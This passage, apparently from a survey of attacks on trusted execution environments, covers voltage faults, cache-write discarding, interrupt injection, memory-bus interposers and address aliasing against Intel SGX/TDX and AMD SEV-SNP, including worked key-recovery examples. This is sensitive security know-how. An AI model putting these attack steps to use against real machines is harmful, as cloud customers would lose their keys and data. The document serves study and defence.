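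In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used this register to cause errors inside SGX enclaves, and reported the problem to Intel in June 2019. They fixed the processor's clock speed and lowered the voltage in small steps until it made mistakes but did not yet crash. The range of voltages that worked was narrow and differed even between chips of the same model. Additions never failed in their tests, but multiplications did, perhaps because signals take a longer path through a multiplier. The errors were rare. On one chip, a particular multiplication had to run at least 500,000 times before it went wrong. With only 100,000 repetitions, the machine crashed before a fault appeared.

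The client version of SGX checks its memory with counters and a Merkle tree, but these checks did not detect the error because it occurs inside the processor package, before the result goes to memory. The encryption engine receives the wrong value, encrypts it and attaches a valid tag. SGX does stop Rowhammer, an older attack in which software flips bits in the memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Data altered by Rowhammer no longer match their tag, so the machine halts.

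Murdock and colleagues first attacked Intel's RSA-CRT code by keeping the voltage low for the whole operation. They got faulty signatures but could not use them, presumably because both halves of the computation were wrong. When they instead restored the voltage after a third of the operation, a single faulty result was enough to factor a 2,048-bit *N*. They also recovered a 128-bit key from an enclave that used the processor's built-in AES instructions. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and the attack needs an error in the eighth. Producing one took about five attempts on average. The error spreads through the last two rounds in a known pattern, so comparing the faulty ciphertext with a correct one rules out nearly all possible keys. The AES attack took a couple of minutes in total.

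The researchers attacked small enclaves they had written around ordinary cryptographic libraries. They also built one attack that does not involve cryptography. In it, an enclave keeps a list of approved software authors and finds an entry's address by multiplying the entry's number by the size of an entry. If the product is wrong, the address can fall outside the enclave, in memory where the attacker has put a fake entry. The enclave then approves the attacker's software, even though the enclave's own code has no bug. The conditions favored the attacker, since the list needed about 530,000 entries and the enclave disclosed which one it was checking. But such multiplications are common. The researchers counted 203 in the trusted part of Microsoft's Open Enclave development kit, which would be slow to check by hand.

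Plundervolt affected every Core processor with SGX from the sixth generation (Skylake) onward. Intel released microcode and BIOS updates in December 2019, as The Hacker News (2019) reported. The BIOS update disables the voltage register, and the microcode update includes the register's status in the machine's attestation, so a verifier can refuse a machine where the register still works. This check matters because the host controls the BIOS. On two of the three machines that another group tested the following year, software could still lower the voltage with the newest BIOS installed.

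### Controlling the voltage with hardware

*VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) avoided the register altogether. A processor gets its core voltage from a regulator chip on the motherboard, which it controls by sending requests over a small bus. On Intel's systems, nothing authenticates these requests. Chen and colleagues built a microcontroller board for about $30, connected it to the bus with two wires, and sent their own requests, which the regulator carried out as if they came from the processor.

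The hardware attack still recovered an RSA key from an enclave on the machine whose updated BIOS actually disabled software voltage control. On another machine, it targeted an unmodified Microsoft sample enclave that encrypts files, producing a usable fault within 15 seconds, and the AES key was computed in about two minutes. The hardware was also more precise than the software method. It could make a multiplication fail in a loop of only 1,680 repetitions, and it caused 53 faults in 60 attempts, three quarters of them within 300 repetitions of the median. An accidental short circuit on the voltage bus damaged a fourth motherboard.

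Chen and colleagues also found a new kind of error in which a processor running at a low voltage sometimes delayed a write to memory, so the next instruction read the old value. In one test, an enclave program stored the length of some data, checked that the length was at most 4, and then copied the data. The stored length was 7, but the check read the older, smaller value and passed, so the program wrote past the permitted range. An attacker could use this kind of error to take control of a program even when the check in its source code is correct.

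Intel replied that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" is outside SGX's threat model, and that the Plundervolt patches were never meant to stop it. This surprised people who had built on SGX. Murdock and colleagues had assumed a year earlier that the threat model included such tampering, and Chen and colleagues list several research systems that rely on SGX to protect them from a malicious cloud operator. Chen and colleagues argue that authenticating the messages on the voltage bus would not be enough, because an attacker could replace the regulator itself. The processor would need to detect voltage drops on its own, as smartcards commonly do.

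Both projects got their evidence from Core processors for laptops and desktops. Murdock and colleagues also tried one older Xeon server chip, which lacked SGX, but the voltage register seemed to have no effect on it.

### Glitching AMD's security processor

On AMD's server processors, an attacker can target the Secure Processor instead of the customer's program. Because the Secure Processor handles the encryption keys and attestations, controlling it gives an attacker more than any single fault in a virtual machine would. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) showed how to take over the Secure Processor with a voltage glitch, a very brief drop in voltage.

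When the machine starts, the Secure Processor first runs a short program from read-only memory. That program loads AMD's public key from a flash chip on the motherboard, compares the key's hash with a stored value, and then uses the key to check the signatures on all further firmware. An attacker can replace the key and firmware on the flash chip, but the comparison then fails and the machine does not start. The researchers lowered the voltage during this comparison. If the glitch worked, the Secure Processor accepted their key and ran their firmware.

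The attack used two wires soldered to the voltage bus, a $30 microcontroller and a $12 flash programmer. Failed attempts mattered little because the equipment reset the machine and tried again, whereas crashing a running enclave destroys the state the attacker wanted to reach. Each attempt took just over three seconds, so the equipment could make about 1,100 an hour, unattended once the right timing was known. The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 EPYC processors, which were all those with SEV on the market at the time.

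An attacker who controls the firmware can use SEV's debugging function to decrypt a virtual machine's memory. The firmware normally permits this only if the customer agreed in advance, but modified firmware can ignore the customer's choice. A cloud administrator could prepare another machine and migrate the virtual machine to it, without touching the machine that runs the target.

The other attack uses attestation keys that the researchers extracted from the chip. They published signatures over the title of their paper, and anyone can verify these with public keys from AMD's servers. Earlier work had extracted such keys on Zen 1 with software alone, by exploiting firmware bugs. On SEV-SNP, a firmware update changes the VCEK, which was supposed to make a stolen key useless. But Buhren and Krachenfels obtained the secret values from which the Secure Processor derives the VCEK, which let them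 compute valid keys for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not released yet. Requiring the latest firmware therefore doesn't protect a verifier against an attacker who has those values. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement.

### Returning a virtual machine to old values

Software can also produce faults without disturbing the electronics. When a program writes to memory, the processor usually changes only the copy in its cache and updates the memory chips later. In *CacheWarp*, Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues made the host discard the cached copy before that update, using an old processor instruction that empties the cache without saving its contents. Intel's processors block the instruction when SGX is on. AMD's normally convert it into a safe version that saves the data first, but the host can switch the conversion off.

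The host pauses a confidential virtual machine just after an important write, saves all the other data in the cache, and discards the rest. When the virtual machine resumes, it reads the previous value from memory. The old ciphertext is genuine, so it decrypts correctly. The Reverse Map Table does not help either, because it checks who writes to a page, and here nobody writes anything. This broke AMD's promise of freshness against software attacks. (An attacker with access to the memory bus can drop writes physically.)

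When a program calls a function, it stores the address to which the function should return. If the host discards that write, the old address stays in memory. The function then returns to where the previous function was supposed to return, and the code there receives the wrong function's result.

Zhang and colleagues used this to log in through OpenSSH, the standard program for remote access to a server. Its password check calls one function to fetch the stored hash of the correct password, then another to hash what the user typed. Because the attack discarded the second function's return address, that function returned to the place where the program expected the stored hash. The program therefore used the hash of the typed password as the stored hash. It then hashed the typed password again, found that the two hashes matched, and let the attacker in. All ten attempts succeeded, each in less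 than ten seconds.

An attack on `sudo`, the usual tool for running a command as the administrator, discarded the write that records which user is asking. The memory still contained zero, which is the administrator's user number. The attack succeeded in 99 of 100 runs.

The researchers ran the OpenSSH attack and evaluated the `sudo` attack on an older Zen 2 processor with SEV-ES, where the host can see more of what the virtual machine is doing. On SEV-SNP they demonstrated only the Bellcore attack on RSA, using a Zen 3 processor and discarding writes at random times. Of 100 attempts, 28 produced a signature that revealed the key, one crashed the system and 71 had no effect. Each attempt took under two seconds, so an attacker can retry instead of timing the discarded writes more precisely. The researchers argue that the other two attacks would also work on SEV-SNP with single-stepping, which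 *SEV-Step* had made reliable there. This seems likely because the underlying flaw is the same.

The researchers informed AMD in April 2023, and AMD said it would fix the flaw for SEV-SNP on Zen 3 with microcode and firmware updates. The researchers also built a purely software defence, a compiler that makes a program save every write to memory and read it back, but it is impractical because benchmark programs ran about 190 times slower.

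### Unwanted interrupts and a shifted stack

An interrupt makes a processor stop what it is doing and run a short operating-system routine called a handler. The hypervisor has to send interrupts to a virtual machine in normal operation, for instance when a network packet arrives. In *HECKLER* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024), the malicious hypervisor sends interrupts that have no legitimate cause.

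Most handlers leave the interrupted program unchanged, but some have wider effects, such as changing the program's registers. Suppose a login program has just put the result of a password check in a register. If the hypervisor then triggers a handler that overwrites that register, the program may accept a wrong password. Encryption and memory ownership rules don't prevent this because the virtual machine's own operating system makes the change.

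Schlüter and colleagues bypassed authentication in OpenSSH and `sudo` on both SEV-SNP and TDX. On SEV-SNP they also corrupted the results of statistical and text-analysis programs written in C, Java and Julia. For a customer who rents a server to analyse data, a wrong result that looks correct could be as damaging as a leak. They found gaps in the existing defences and proposed guidelines for new ones. Defence is difficult because an operating system inside a CVM still contains handlers written for a trusted hypervisor.

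StackWarp, which the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany disclosed in January 2026, uses another setting that the host controls. A program keeps return addresses and temporary values in an area of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. AMD's processors have a circuit, the stack engine, that speeds up changes to this pointer. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in AMD's control registers, including undocumented bits, and watched for effects on a virtual machine. They found one bit that switches the stack engine on or off.

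The attack depends on simultaneous multithreading (or hyperthreading), in which one physical core runs two programs at once. The two threads share the control bit, but the processor does not properly synchronize the engine's state between them. An attacker on one thread can therefore change the bit and shift the stack pointer of a CVM running on the other. The protected program then reads its data or its return address from the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues could control the shift exactly, without reading or altering the encrypted memory.

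The researchers demonstrated four complete attacks on SEV-SNP. They recovered an RSA-CRT key, bypassed OpenSSH's password check, became administrator through `sudo`, and ran code of their choice in the virtual machine's operating system. According to The Hacker News, one faulty signature was enough to recover a 2,048-bit RSA key. The flaw is in all of AMD's designs from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and the affected product lines run from the EPYC 7003 series to the current 9005. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, before the public disclosure, and scheduled further patches for some embedded processors for April 2026. According to CISPA, operators can load the new microcode without restarting the machine. Switching off hyperthreading also prevents the attack but reduces the server's capacity.

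AMD rated StackWarp medium severity (4.6 out of 10), but the researchers consider SEV-SNP's integrity fully broken. Part of the difference is probably that the general scoring system treats the need for administrator rights as an obstacle for the attacker. This is hardly an obstacle when attacking a TEE, because the host has those rights from the start.

### The access each attack requires

| Attack | Access | Demonstrated on | Main result | Repair |
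|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plundervolt | Software with control of the host | SGX on Core processors, Skylake and later | RSA and AES keys | BIOS and microcode, December 2019 |
| VoltPillager | An open case, two wires on the voltage bus, and software on the host | SGX on seventh- and ninth-generation Core processors | RSA and AES keys | None, since Intel considers it out of scope |
| Glitching the Secure Processor | Soldered wires and a rewritten flash chip | EPYC, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Custom firmware and attestation keys | None announced to the researchers |
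| CacheWarp | Software with control of the host | SEV-ES on Zen 2, SEV-SNP on Zen 3 | RSA key, login and administrator rights | Microcode and firmware for SEV-SNP on Zen 3 |
| Heckler | Software with control of the host | SEV-SNP and TDX | Login and administrator rights, wrong results | Guidelines from the researchers |
| StackWarp | Software with control of the host, and hyperthreading on | SEV-SNP, with the flaw present from Zen 1 to Zen 5 | RSA key, login and control of the virtual machine | Microcode, July and October 2025 |

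An intruder who takes over a cloud provider's hypervisors could run the four software attacks remotely, on every vulnerable machine at once. These attacks are also the easiest to fix. Plundervolt, CacheWarp and StackWarp each depend on a setting that the host can change while protected code is running, and a microcode update can block those changes.

VoltPillager requires physical access to the machine, and its hardware must stay connected while the enclave runs. An attacker could attach the wires in a short visit, but Chen and colleagues note that opening the case and reaching the bus without switching the machine off would be hard. An operator who owns the machine can avoid this difficulty by installing the hardware before the enclave starts or by ordering motherboards with the circuit built in.

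Glitching the Secure Processor takes more work at the start, because it requires soldering and finding the right timing for each processor. But the attacker needs to do this only once to get a chip's keys, and can then use them against customers on machines that nobody has opened. The program that Buhren and Krachenfels attacked is in read-only memory, so AMD cannot replace it on processors it has already sold.

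## Deterministic encryption and reading the memory bus

An attacker can also observe the encrypted data a processor sends to memory, without interfering with the processor. SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all encrypt this data with AES, which nobody knows a practical way to break. But today's server processors encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who sees the same ciphertext twice at one address knows that the data were the same both times. That can be enough to work out a program's secret key without learning the key that encrypts the memory.

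### Encrypting the same block twice

AES encrypts blocks of 16 bytes. If a processor applied it to every block in the same way, all blocks full of zeros would look alike, and an observer could see a rough outline of what is in memory. Intel's server processors avoid this with a mode called AES-XTS, and AMD's use a close relative called XEX (XOR-Encrypt-XOR). Both compute

*C* = E_K1(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

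where *P* is the plaintext block, *C* is the ciphertext, and E_K1 is AES encryption with the key K1. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. *T*, called the tweak, depends on the block's physical address. In AES-XTS, it comes from encrypting the block's location with a second key, K2. AMD's tweak has also included a random value, chosen each time the machine starts, since the second generation of EPYC.

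In a toy version with four-bit blocks, suppose address A has the tweak 0011, address B has 1001, and a program stores 0101 at both. At A, the first XOR gives 0110. If the cipher turns that into 1101, the second XOR gives 1110. At B, the first XOR gives 1100. If the cipher turns that into 0010, the second XOR gives 1011. The same data therefore produce different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the calculation changes between writes, so the memory chip receives 1110 whenever the program stores 0101 at A. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) points out that on AMD's processors the tweaks stay the same for as long as the confidential virtual machine exists.

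The client version of SGX did not have this weakness because each write used a new counter value. Suppose a program sets a customer's balance to 100, then to 20, then to 100 again. Client SGX sends three unrelated ciphertexts to memory. With AES-XTS, the first and third ciphertexts are identical, so an observer learns that the balance has returned to its earlier value. An observer who knew the earlier value, perhaps from having made the payment, also knows the current one. Intel removed the counters on servers to protect much more memory.

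### From matching ciphertexts to a secret key

Constant-time code does not solve this problem, because it keeps the secret from affecting which addresses the program accesses but does not hide whether the data at those addresses change.

An AMD white paper for software developers (2022) gives the example of the Montgomery ladder, a common signing routine that works through a secret number bit by bit. At each bit, it calls a function that swaps two values in memory if the bit is 1 and leaves them in place if it is 0. The constant-time version of this function writes both values back either way, so its cache activity doesn't depend on the bit. But the two ciphertexts change only when the bit is 1, because otherwise the function writes back the values that were already there. An observer who compares the ciphertexts before and after each call can therefore recover the secret number.

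To sign a message with ECDSA, a program picks a random nonce *k* and computes *kG*, a public point *G* on an elliptic curve added to itself *k* times. Many libraries speed this up by first storing some small multiples of *G* in a table. They then process *k* a few bits at a time. For each group, they double the running result once per bit and add the table entry that the group selects. Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked this method on Intel's processors in *TEE.fail*.

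A constant-time program reads the whole table at every step and copies the entry it needs to a fixed place in memory, labelled *R* in the example below. Someone who sees only addresses observes the same sequence for every *k*, but the ciphertext at *R* depends on which entry the program copied.

For example, a table with four entries, 0*G*, 1*G*, 2*G* and 3*G*, uses two bits of *k* per lookup. *R* has its own address and therefore its own tweak, so the attacker needs to know each entry's ciphertext at that address. The entries are multiples of a public point and contain no secrets, so the attacker can have the processor encrypt the same values there and build a dictionary. Suppose the ciphertexts, each shortened here to one byte, are A7 for 0*G*, 3C for 1*G*, E1 for 2*G* and 58 for 3*G*. The program signs with *k* = 155, which is 10011011 in binary.

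| Ciphertext seen at *R* | Matching entry | Bits of *k* | The program's running result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 2*G* | 10 | 2*G* |
| 3C | 1*G* | 01 | 4 × 2*G* + 1*G* = 9*G* |
| E1 | 2*G* | 10 | 4 × 9*G* + 2*G* = 38*G* |
| 58 | 3*G* | 11 | 4 × 38*G* + 3*G* = 155*G* |

The attacker joins the four pairs of bits to recover *k*. Even without the dictionary, the attacker would see that the first and third lookups used the same entry and that the second and fourth used two other entries. That leaves 24 possible values of *k* instead of 256, and the attacker could test each against the signature.

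Knowing *k* gives the signer's private key *d*, because the ECDSA formula given earlier rearranges to

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*s*·*k* − *h*) mod *n*

With the made-up values *n* = 199, *h* = 17, *r* = 61 and *s* = 163, the bracket is 174 modulo 199 and *r*⁻¹ is 62, so *d* is 42. The attacks on TDX that counted instructions leaked only a few bits of each nonce and had to combine many signatures. A table lookup leaks every group of bits in *k*, so one signature is enough.

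### Watching addresses

To read the memory bus, an attacker needs an interposer, a circuit board that fits between the processor and a memory module. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019; presented at USENIX Security 2020) describes Membuster, an attack that used an interposer against the client version of SGX. The data were of no use because client SGX encrypts with fresh counters. But the processor sends addresses unencrypted, since ordinary memory chips have no circuit to decrypt them.

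The addresses show which 64-byte line the enclave is reading or writing. Page faults are less precise, and they interrupt the enclave, which can allow it to detect the attack. Membuster doesn't interrupt the enclave, and defences that divide up the cache or watch for page faults don't help against it.

The main difficulty was that an address appears on the bus only if the data are not already in the processor's cache. Lee and colleagues used a modified SGX driver to shrink the part of the cache available to the addresses they wanted to observe, and stopped the operating system from swapping out the pages containing those addresses. They compared the recorded addresses with the patterns that known inputs produce. They tested the attack on Hunspell, a spell checker, and Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. A single uninterrupted run revealed most of the sensitive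 data in each.

Recording the bus also takes fast equipment. Lee and colleagues calculated that the addresses alone on a 1,200 MHz DDR4 bus amount to 4.47 GiB per second, so an analyzer with 64 GiB of memory fills up in about 14 seconds. One such analyzer cost $170,000. Chuang and colleagues cite this figure as the accepted price of a bus attack and call it vastly overestimated. The figure was already misleading in 2019, because Lee and colleagues also found two analyzers for rent at $6,500 and $8,000 a month, which a dishonest employee at a cloud provider could have afforded.

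### Reading ciphertext without an interposer

AMD's processors allowed the hypervisor to read a confidential virtual machine's memory in encrypted form, so an attacker could see ciphertext without any extra hardware. SGX and TDX instead return dummy data when the host tries to read protected memory.

*CIPHERLEAKS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) was the first attack to exploit this. Whenever a virtual machine stops, the processor encrypts its register contents and always saves them at the same address. A malicious hypervisor can interrupt the virtual machine repeatedly, build a dictionary of register values and their ciphertexts, and use it to follow a calculation. The researchers used this method to steal RSA and ECDSA private keys from OpenSSL's constant-time code.

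AMD responded with a feature that mixes a new random value into the registers each time the processor saves them, so saving the same values again produces different ciphertext. The rest of memory lacks this protection. The feature requires SEV-SNP, so it was not available on first- and second-generation EPYC processors. *A Systematic Look at Ciphertext Side Channels on AMD SEV-SNP*, by Li, Wilke and colleagues, then showed that the same leak can occur in any page of memory, including the stack and the operating system's data.

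For ordinary memory, AMD asks developers in a 2022 white paper to change their programs. A program can pad an eight-byte secret with an eight-byte counter and increase the counter at each write, so that the whole block encrypts differently every time. It can also write the result of a conditional swap to a new address, where an observer has no earlier ciphertext to compare it with. Wichelmann, Pätschke and colleagues (2022) developed Cipherfix, a tool that hardens existing programs against these leaks. Padding uses extra memory, and someone still has to decide which data need it.

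All these attacks required a value to appear more than once at the same address. Heracles removed this requirement. A hypervisor sometimes moves a virtual machine's pages to other parts of memory, and AMD's trusted hardware does this on request, re-encrypting each page with the tweaks for its new address. The attacker notes the ciphertext of a secret, sends the virtual machine data containing a guess, for instance over the network, and asks the hardware to swap the pages holding the guess and the secret. The guess is now at the secret's old address, so if its ciphertext matches the one the attacker noted, the guess was right.

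Guessing a random 16-byte block would take 2¹²⁷ tries on average, which is infeasible. Schlüter and colleagues therefore looked for programs that change a block one byte at a time, since each new byte has only 256 possible values. They could also force a common copying instruction to work byte by byte. This let them recover passwords typed into `sudo` and the `bash` shell, keys from the cryptographic library Mbed TLS, and cookies from a web server. In *Relocate-Vote*, Yan, Huang and colleagues abused memory-management commands to find out how often the same values occur at different addresses. In May 2025, AMD published a new version of its firmware interface that can restrict page moves.

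AMD's more thorough remedy is Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of Zen 5 EPYC processors that stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext. Schlüter and colleagues expect such a restriction to stop Heracles and every earlier ciphertext attack by a hypervisor on SEV-SNP. They could not test the feature's effect on performance because they could not enable it on their Zen 5 machines.

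Ciphertext Hiding does not protect against an interposer. It controls what the processor returns when the host's software tries to read protected memory, but an interposer reads the signals outside the processor, which still carry deterministic ciphertext. In 2022, AMD's white paper had already listed both a malicious hypervisor and someone monitoring the memory bus as possible attackers.

### WireTap

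In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, which applied the ciphertext attack to the server version of SGX on a third-generation Xeon with DDR4 memory. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the interposer costs less than $1,000 to build from second-hand electronics.

Cheap equipment is normally too slow for a modern memory bus, because an analyzer has to take samples at least as fast as the bus runs. But whoever controls the machine can slow the bus down. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the WireTap researchers slowed the bus to 1,333 million transfers per second. Standard DDR4 runs at 1,600 to 3,200 million.

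The researchers also emptied the processor's cache so that the enclave's data had to cross the bus. They built a dictionary of ciphertexts and used it against Intel's quoting enclave, the program that signs SGX attestations. They recovered its attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek. Foreshadow had exposed the same kind of key in 2018, but Intel could fix that flaw with a microcode update.

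### TEE.fail

Several of the same researchers then moved to DDR5, the faster memory that current servers use. Chuang and colleagues built an interposer for less than $1,000, using tweezers and simple soldering irons, and connected it to an outdated logic analyzer not designed for this purpose. They attacked SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon processors and SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 among the platforms concerned.

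Their equipment could observe only one memory channel. Intel requires at least eight DDR5 modules for SGX and TDX, and each module has two channels, so the data they wanted would usually have travelled over one of the other 15. They solved this with software on the host.

1. *Find the right addresses.* The researchers worked out how the processor distributes physical addresses among the modules and channels.
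2. *Put the target there.* They modified the operating system's kernel so that it placed the enclave's interesting data on the channel they were watching.
3. *Force the data onto the bus.* They flushed the data from the cache, so that the processor had to fetch them from memory again.
4. *Pause at the right moment.* They used a controlled-channel attack to stop and restart the enclave, and synchronized the analyzer with it.

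The target on Intel's machines was the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which holds the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) and uses it to certify the quoting enclave. Both SGX and TDX depend on this enclave. Chuang and colleagues observed one signing operation, matched its table lookups against their dictionary, and recovered the PCK.

The machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, meaning Intel's records showed no missing security updates, so a verifier that followed Intel's advice would have accepted it. With the PCK, the researchers could approve their own attestation keys and sign reports for either product. WireTap had obtained a key one level lower, which worked only for SGX.

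Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a press account that calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack. That figure presumably leaves out the time to build the interposer, prepare the kernel and study the memory layout. An attacker would not have to repeat most of that work for a second machine of the same model.

Hardening Intel's own enclaves would not be enough to stop the attack. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain that runs private contracts inside SGX. All the computers that validate its transactions share one master key. The researchers obtained that key without an attestation key, by using the interposer to read a private key directly from the Secret enclave on one machine.

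On an AMD Zen 5 processor that supports Ciphertext Hiding, the attack extracted signing keys from OpenSSL's constant-time ECDSA code in a confidential virtual machine. These keys belonged to the program in the virtual machine. The attack did not extract the VCEK, which signs AMD's attestations. Neither vendor plans to fix this, since both exclude such physical attacks from their threat models.

| Attack | Access | What the attacker reads | Affected product | What it revealed |
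|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster | Interposer and a modified SGX driver | Addresses | Client SGX | Data from a spell checker and Memcached |
| CipherLeaks | Software with control of the host | Ciphertext of saved registers | SEV-ES and SEV-SNP | RSA and ECDSA keys |
| Heracles | Software with control of the host | Ciphertext of ordinary memory | SEV-SNP | Passwords, keys and cookies |
| WireTap | Interposer and control of the host | Ciphertext on a DDR4 bus | Server SGX | SGX attestation key |
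| TEE.fail | Interposer and control of the host | Ciphertext on a DDR5 bus | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Intel's PCK and ECDSA keys |

### What a passive interposer cannot do

WireTap and TEE.fail recover data only when the attacker can list the possible values in advance. A table of multiples of *G* is ideal because it has few entries and all of them are public. If a program loads a random 16-byte key from memory, the attacker can't match the ciphertext to a value because there are 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Intel's announcement describes the attack as one on "low entropy" data, meaning data with few likely values.

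However, the way a program stores its data can make a secret easier to guess. AMD's white paper describes an eight-byte secret that starts on the last byte of one block and continues into the next. If the rest of the first block never changes, that block has only 256 possible ciphertexts, and an attacker may be able to work out the secret's first byte.

Monitoring only one memory channel limits the attacker less when the target is small, such as a signing key, because the host can move the relevant page to that channel. Copying a large amount of memory would be harder. The attacker would need more interposers or would have to move the data through the monitored channel piece by piece, and would still get only ciphertext.

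An intruder with only physical access would also fail, because the published attacks rely on the host to place the data, empty the cache and pause the program. Lee and colleagues installed their interposer before starting the machine, so an intruder would probably also have to cause a restart. The machine's operator has physical access, controls the host and can restart the machine.

Both interposers are passive, meaning they copy the signals without changing them. The processor still receives the correct data, so the attacker cannot change a program's result or restore an old value. The optional integrity tags in TDX offer no protection against these interposers because they only detect altered memory.

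## Attacks that make memory stale or misdirected

WireTap and TEE.fail copied the traffic between processor and memory without changing it, so the attackers had to work out what each ciphertext meant. An attacker who can also change what the processor reads back does not need to know this, because the processor will decrypt any ciphertext that was encrypted with the right key for the right address. TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX keep no record of which ciphertext is newest, so they accept an old one that an attacker has saved and put back. This is called a replay attack.

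BadRAM (2024) and Battering RAM (2025) replay old data by sending the processor's reads and writes to the wrong memory cell. DDRop (2026) prevents new data from reaching the cell. CacheWarp also discards writes, but inside the processor's cache, where AMD could fix the problem with an update.

### How client SGX detected old data

*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the engine Intel built for the first version of SGX. The engine's design assumes that only the inside of the processor package is secure. In a talk the same year, Gueron (2016) defined integrity as getting back the data the processor most recently wrote, so his definition includes freshness.

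The engine used a tree of counters. Suppose again that a customer's balance falls from 100 to 20. With made-up counter values and only three levels, the purchase changes the following:

| Item | Where it is | Before the purchase | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted balance | Memory | 100 | 20 |
| Counter for the balance | Memory | 7 | 8 |
| Counter for a group of eight such counters | Memory | 31 | 32 |
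| Top counter | Processor | 500 | 501 |

Each item in memory has a tag that depends on a counter. The balance's tag depends on the balance's own counter, and the tag on each group of counters depends on the counter one level up.

An attacker who restores the old ciphertext and its old tag fails because the tag was computed with counter value 7, and the counter is now 8. The attacker can restore the 7 too, since that counter is in ordinary memory. But the tag on its group of counters was computed when the counter one level up was 31, and that counter is now 32. Restoring the 31 also fails, because its tag was computed when the top counter was 500. The top counter is now 501, and it is inside the processor, where the attacker cannot change it.

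### Why Intel removed the tree

The 256 MB limit of client SGX was enough for a password manager or a fingerprint check. But developers had started to put whole applications into enclaves, and cloud providers wanted to run many enclaves on machines with several processors.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why the tree could not grow to that size. To cover more memory, Intel could either keep more top-level counters on the chip or add levels to the tree. Covering ten times the memory with more counters takes ten times the on-chip storage. Each new level multiplies the protected memory by eight, but it also takes up memory and adds another value that the processor may have to fetch before it can use the data.

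The server version's 512 GB per processor (1 TB on a machine with two) is 2,048 times 256 MB, so the tree would need four more levels with the same on-chip storage. If the tags and tree still needed about 25% extra space, they would take up 128 GB per processor. Intel removed the tree instead, which left only a small encryption delay on each memory access.

Johnson and colleagues compare the two versions of SGX and list integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks as lost. They add in a note that the new encryption keeps data confidential only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, not from one who watches it change. Intel had therefore published the weakness behind all the interposer attacks on server SGX four years before researchers demonstrated them.

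The tree had also stopped some software attacks. In one, software changes a memory module's settings so that writes do not persist. In another, software makes a second address point to protected memory. Johnson and colleagues considered this second attack the largest remaining concern once the tree was removed.

### Two addresses for one cell

Aliasing means that two addresses reach the same memory cell. It is often harmless, as when an operating system lets two programs share a page and uses the page tables to control each program's access. It is dangerous when it happens below the page tables, between physical addresses, because the processor's access rules also use physical addresses. If the rules protect address A but not address B, and both reach the same cell, an attacker can access the cell through B.

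Intel added two defences to replace the tree's protection against software attacks. The first is the ownership bit, stored in spare bits of server memory normally used for error correction. Ordinary software that reads an enclave's line gets a fixed value, even through an alias. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor treats this as an attack on the enclave and disables SGX.

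This bit does not help when both addresses are inside the protected region, because an enclave wrote the line either way. A malicious enclave could then use an alias to reach another enclave's memory. Johnson and colleagues write that no hardware can detect this while the machine is running. The second defence therefore runs at startup, when trusted firmware tests all the protected memory for addresses that overwrite each other. TDX has the same two defences, but SEV-SNP had neither until 2024.

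### BadRAM

Each memory module has a Serial Presence Detect (SPD) chip that stores the module's size and speed, which the processor reads at startup. BadRAM changes the recorded size so that the processor uses addresses that do not exist.

Suppose a memory module has four cells, with the binary addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11, but its SPD chip reports eight. The processor then sends three-digit addresses, from 000 to 111. The module ignores the first digit, so 001 and 101 both reach cell 01. If a confidential virtual machine owns address 001, SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table stops the host from writing there. But the table doesn't assign 101 to the virtual machine, so the host can use that address to overwrite the virtual machine's data.

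The project page *Rogue Memory* puts the equipment cost at about $10, for a $5 microcontroller, a socket to hold the module and a 9-volt power source. The researchers, from KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham, could find the aliases on a machine within minutes. The rest of the attack runs in software on the host, and no extra hardware stays in the server.

The host can use an alias to copy, corrupt or replay a virtual machine's ciphertext. The Reverse Map Table is even more useful to the attacker, because AMD keeps it unencrypted in ordinary memory, where the host can edit it directly through an alias. An attacker can swap the locations of a virtual machine's pages to run code inside the virtual machine and decrypt its memory. The researchers also forged SEV-SNP's attestation reports, which would let an operator add a backdoor to a customer's virtual machine without the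 customer noticing. Wilke, one of the researchers, believes this undermines all trust in SEV-SNP.

The same attack failed on server SGX and TDX, where the startup check and the ownership bits detected it. On client SGX, the researchers could see which encrypted lines changed, but the integrity tree prevented replay. Observing those changes partly reproduced Membuster at a far lower cost.

AMD's fix follows Intel's approach. New firmware treats the information on the SPD chip as untrusted and checks the memory configuration at startup. According to *Rogue Memory*, most cloud providers were likely to have installed the firmware by publication.

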